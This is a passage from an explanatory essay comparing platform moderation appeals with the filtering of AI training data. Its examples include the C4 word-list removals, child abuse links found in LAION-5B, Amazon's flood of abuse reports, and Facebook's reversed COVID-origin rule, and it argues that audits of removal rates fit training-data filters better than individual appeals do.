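| Platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 72% of decisions, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. If it had counted these default rulings, its reversal rate would have been 88%. The body User Rights reports finding the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but that figure seems to include many such defaults. Of the cases about restricted content in which User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information.

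Users who win a dispute may still not get their post back. The dispute body User Rights reports that content ended up as it had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of cases about Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. Still, the gap between the companies is too wide to blame on the dispute bodies alone.

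### What the appeals leave out

A reversal rate of 52% is possible even when far fewer than half of all removals are wrong, because users whose posts were wrongly removed may appeal more often than others. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them by mistake. One in ten of the wrongly treated users appeals, and so does one in a hundred of the others. That makes 10,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones, so a perfect reviewer would reverse 53% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. Meta's own estimate of about one wrong removal in ten is therefore compatible with the Centre's results.

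In the same example, 90,000 mistakes never reach a reviewer. These are unlikely to be random, because appealing takes time, confidence and often a second language. The Centre accepts posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but its forms are available in only seven, which don't include Arabic. In 2024, a third of the appeals to the Oversight Board came from the United States and Canada and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa, but those shares don't show where Meta makes the most mistakes.

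A platform can itself refer some decisions for review when no user has appealed. In a case the Board announced in December 2026, Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. The account holder didn't appeal, but Meta referred its decision to the Board because it found such cases hard to judge. Referrals like this help with difficult questions but are much less likely to reveal mistakes the company hasn't noticed.

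### C4 and the missing appellant

Developers don't tell authors when a filter removes their work from training data, so authors never contest the removals. Only the developer's staff, and any outsiders who can see what the filter removed, can find a mistake.

Outsiders were able to find wrong removals in C4. Google's researchers published scripts for recreating the dataset, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put three versions online: one with only the language filter applied, one with every filter except the word list, and the final one. Anyone could compare the last two to see which pages the word list had removed. They also offered a search index and a public forum for discussing problems. The findings in earlier sections about dialects and gay and lesbian people came from this comparison, and nobody whose page was removed had to complain first.

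It was easier for researchers to use than for the authors. Dodge and colleagues planned to host the search index only until the end of 2021. Without it, the woman with the blog would have to download both versions, 685 gigabytes of compressed text, to be sure that the word list had removed her page. In 2023 The Washington Post published a tool for looking up websites in C4. She could use it to find out whether her site was there, but not why a page was missing.

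Nobody was obliged to correct the mistake once it was found, either. A forum has no deadline for replies, and Dodge and colleagues could only recommend that developers stop using word lists. C4 still made up 15% of the training mix when Meta trained its first Llama models in 2023.

### LAION-5B and the harmful images that stayed in

Public data also lets outsiders find false negatives. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

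In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. He couldn't lawfully collect and look at such images, so he started with links that LAION's own classifier had rated very likely to be unsafe. He then used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprint-matching tool, to look for known abuse images. He extended the search with other methods and found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. That was a minimum, since fingerprints can't match abuse images that nobody has catalogued, and many links no longer worked.

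LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after child protection organisations had helped it check the links against their lists. LAION removed 2,236 links, some of which were probably already dead. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new release and delete the same entries, but LAION couldn't make them do it, and models already trained on the old data didn't change.

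Random checks also have limits. About one link in 2.6 million was on the lists, so even a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly have contained none. Sampling can reveal that a filter often removes harmless medical pages, but to find something this rare and serious, an auditor needs a targeted search and often help from organisations that can legally hold the evidence.

Openness also carries a risk here, because a list of links that helps auditors find abuse images could help other people find them. LAION therefore had good reason to take the list down before repairing it.

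### Amazon's million reports

Outsiders can't search a company's private training data, so they have to rely on what the company reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, receives reports of suspected abuse material under US law and passes them to the police. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Center had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from about 67,000 the year before. Amazon had sent the great majority, after scanning data it had gathered to train AI.

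Amazon said it removed the material before training its models. It also said it had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. So the figure is good evidence that Amazon flagged a huge number of files, but not that its data contained a million abuse images. Amazon didn't publish the share of false positives, and nobody outside the company could work it out.

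A cautious threshold makes sense for training, because losing some harmless pictures does little damage, while keeping an abuse image seriously wrongs the child in it. But a false report takes up investigators' time. The Center said it couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the images came from. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and didn't have those details. If developers recorded the address of every file they collect, their reports would be more useful and their filters easier to check.

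### When the rule was the mistake

Some removals are correct under a rule that the company later abandons. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. On the same day, President Biden announced that he had asked US intelligence agencies to investigate further. Facebook now treated the question as open, though it hadn't decided that the claim was true.

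After that, anyone could post the claim. But people whose posts had disappeared in March had already missed the discussion they wanted to join, so even on a platform, changing a rule doesn't undo all of its effects.

Suppose a developer had used the same rule to filter training data that March. Changing the rule in May would not have changed a model that was already trained. Its training data would have included many articles that dismissed the claim and few that took it seriously, so users might have kept getting answers that presented the matter as settled. The developer would have had to train the model further on the removed pages or wait for the next model.

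Further training may not fill a gap quickly, since it was hard to teach EleutherAI's filtered models what they had missed. Web search might fill it sooner, but only if the model runs a search, and a model that has learned that a question is settled may not run one.

Old filtering rules last longer in datasets than in models. A developer who downloads a filtered dataset inherits every decision behind it, including those its makers now regret. Dates and version numbers would help, because the next developer could at least see that a filter came from, for example, March 2021 and ask whether its rules still make sense.

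### Does leaving out a page wrong its author?

Wrong removals may not require an appeals process, because many authors would be glad to have their work filtered out. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that website owners had fully closed about 5% of C4's text to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions were about a year old or less. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their work out of commercial text and data mining, but it doesn't give anyone a right to have their work included.

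The objection is convincing for a single page. The woman's blog loses no readers, and no developer promised to train on it. If an author wanted to be left out, a mistaken removal even does what she wanted.

A few authors do lose something when a filter removes their pages. A clinic may publish advice partly in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, and people who write in Breton may want software to learn the language. It's hard to argue, though, that the developer wrongs them by not helping. An author could also feel insulted to learn that a program had classed their account of abuse as toxic. That is unlikely while the label stays inside the pipeline, but it would happen if the developer published the page's address next to the word "toxic". A list of removed pages should therefore name the filter and say that a match is not a judgement on the author.

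Wrong removals hurt the people who use a model more than the people who wrote the removed pages. If filters remove most harmless writing about coming out, a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice may get a worse answer. If they remove most African American English, the model may misinterpret questions from people who speak it, as DeepMind's experiment with filtered models suggests. These users may never have written a web page, so they have no removal to appeal, and the people whose pages were removed may not care.

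Individual appeals are a poor fit for training data because an author who won would get one page restored, which would hardly affect the model. An audit that compares how much harmless text a filter removes from each group or subject measures the loss that matters and can lead to a change in the filter.

An audit also doesn't have to override authors who want their text kept out of training data. A developer who finds that a filter has removed too much African American English can make up the shortage with other text from speakers who have agreed to its use. A platform can't substitute in this way, because an author whose post was wrongly removed needs that post restored.

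Auditors could still use complaints to decide where to look, as Meta could have done much sooner with the appeals about the Colombian cartoon. The complaints needn't come from the people who wrote the removed text. Appeals Centre Europe already accepts disputes from organisations as well as individuals, and in 39% of its eligible cases, the complainant wanted someone else's post removed. A patients' association could likewise tell a developer that its chatbot gives poor answers about endometriosis. But poor answers can have many causes, and the association can't show that a filter is one of them unless it can see a sample of the removed pages.
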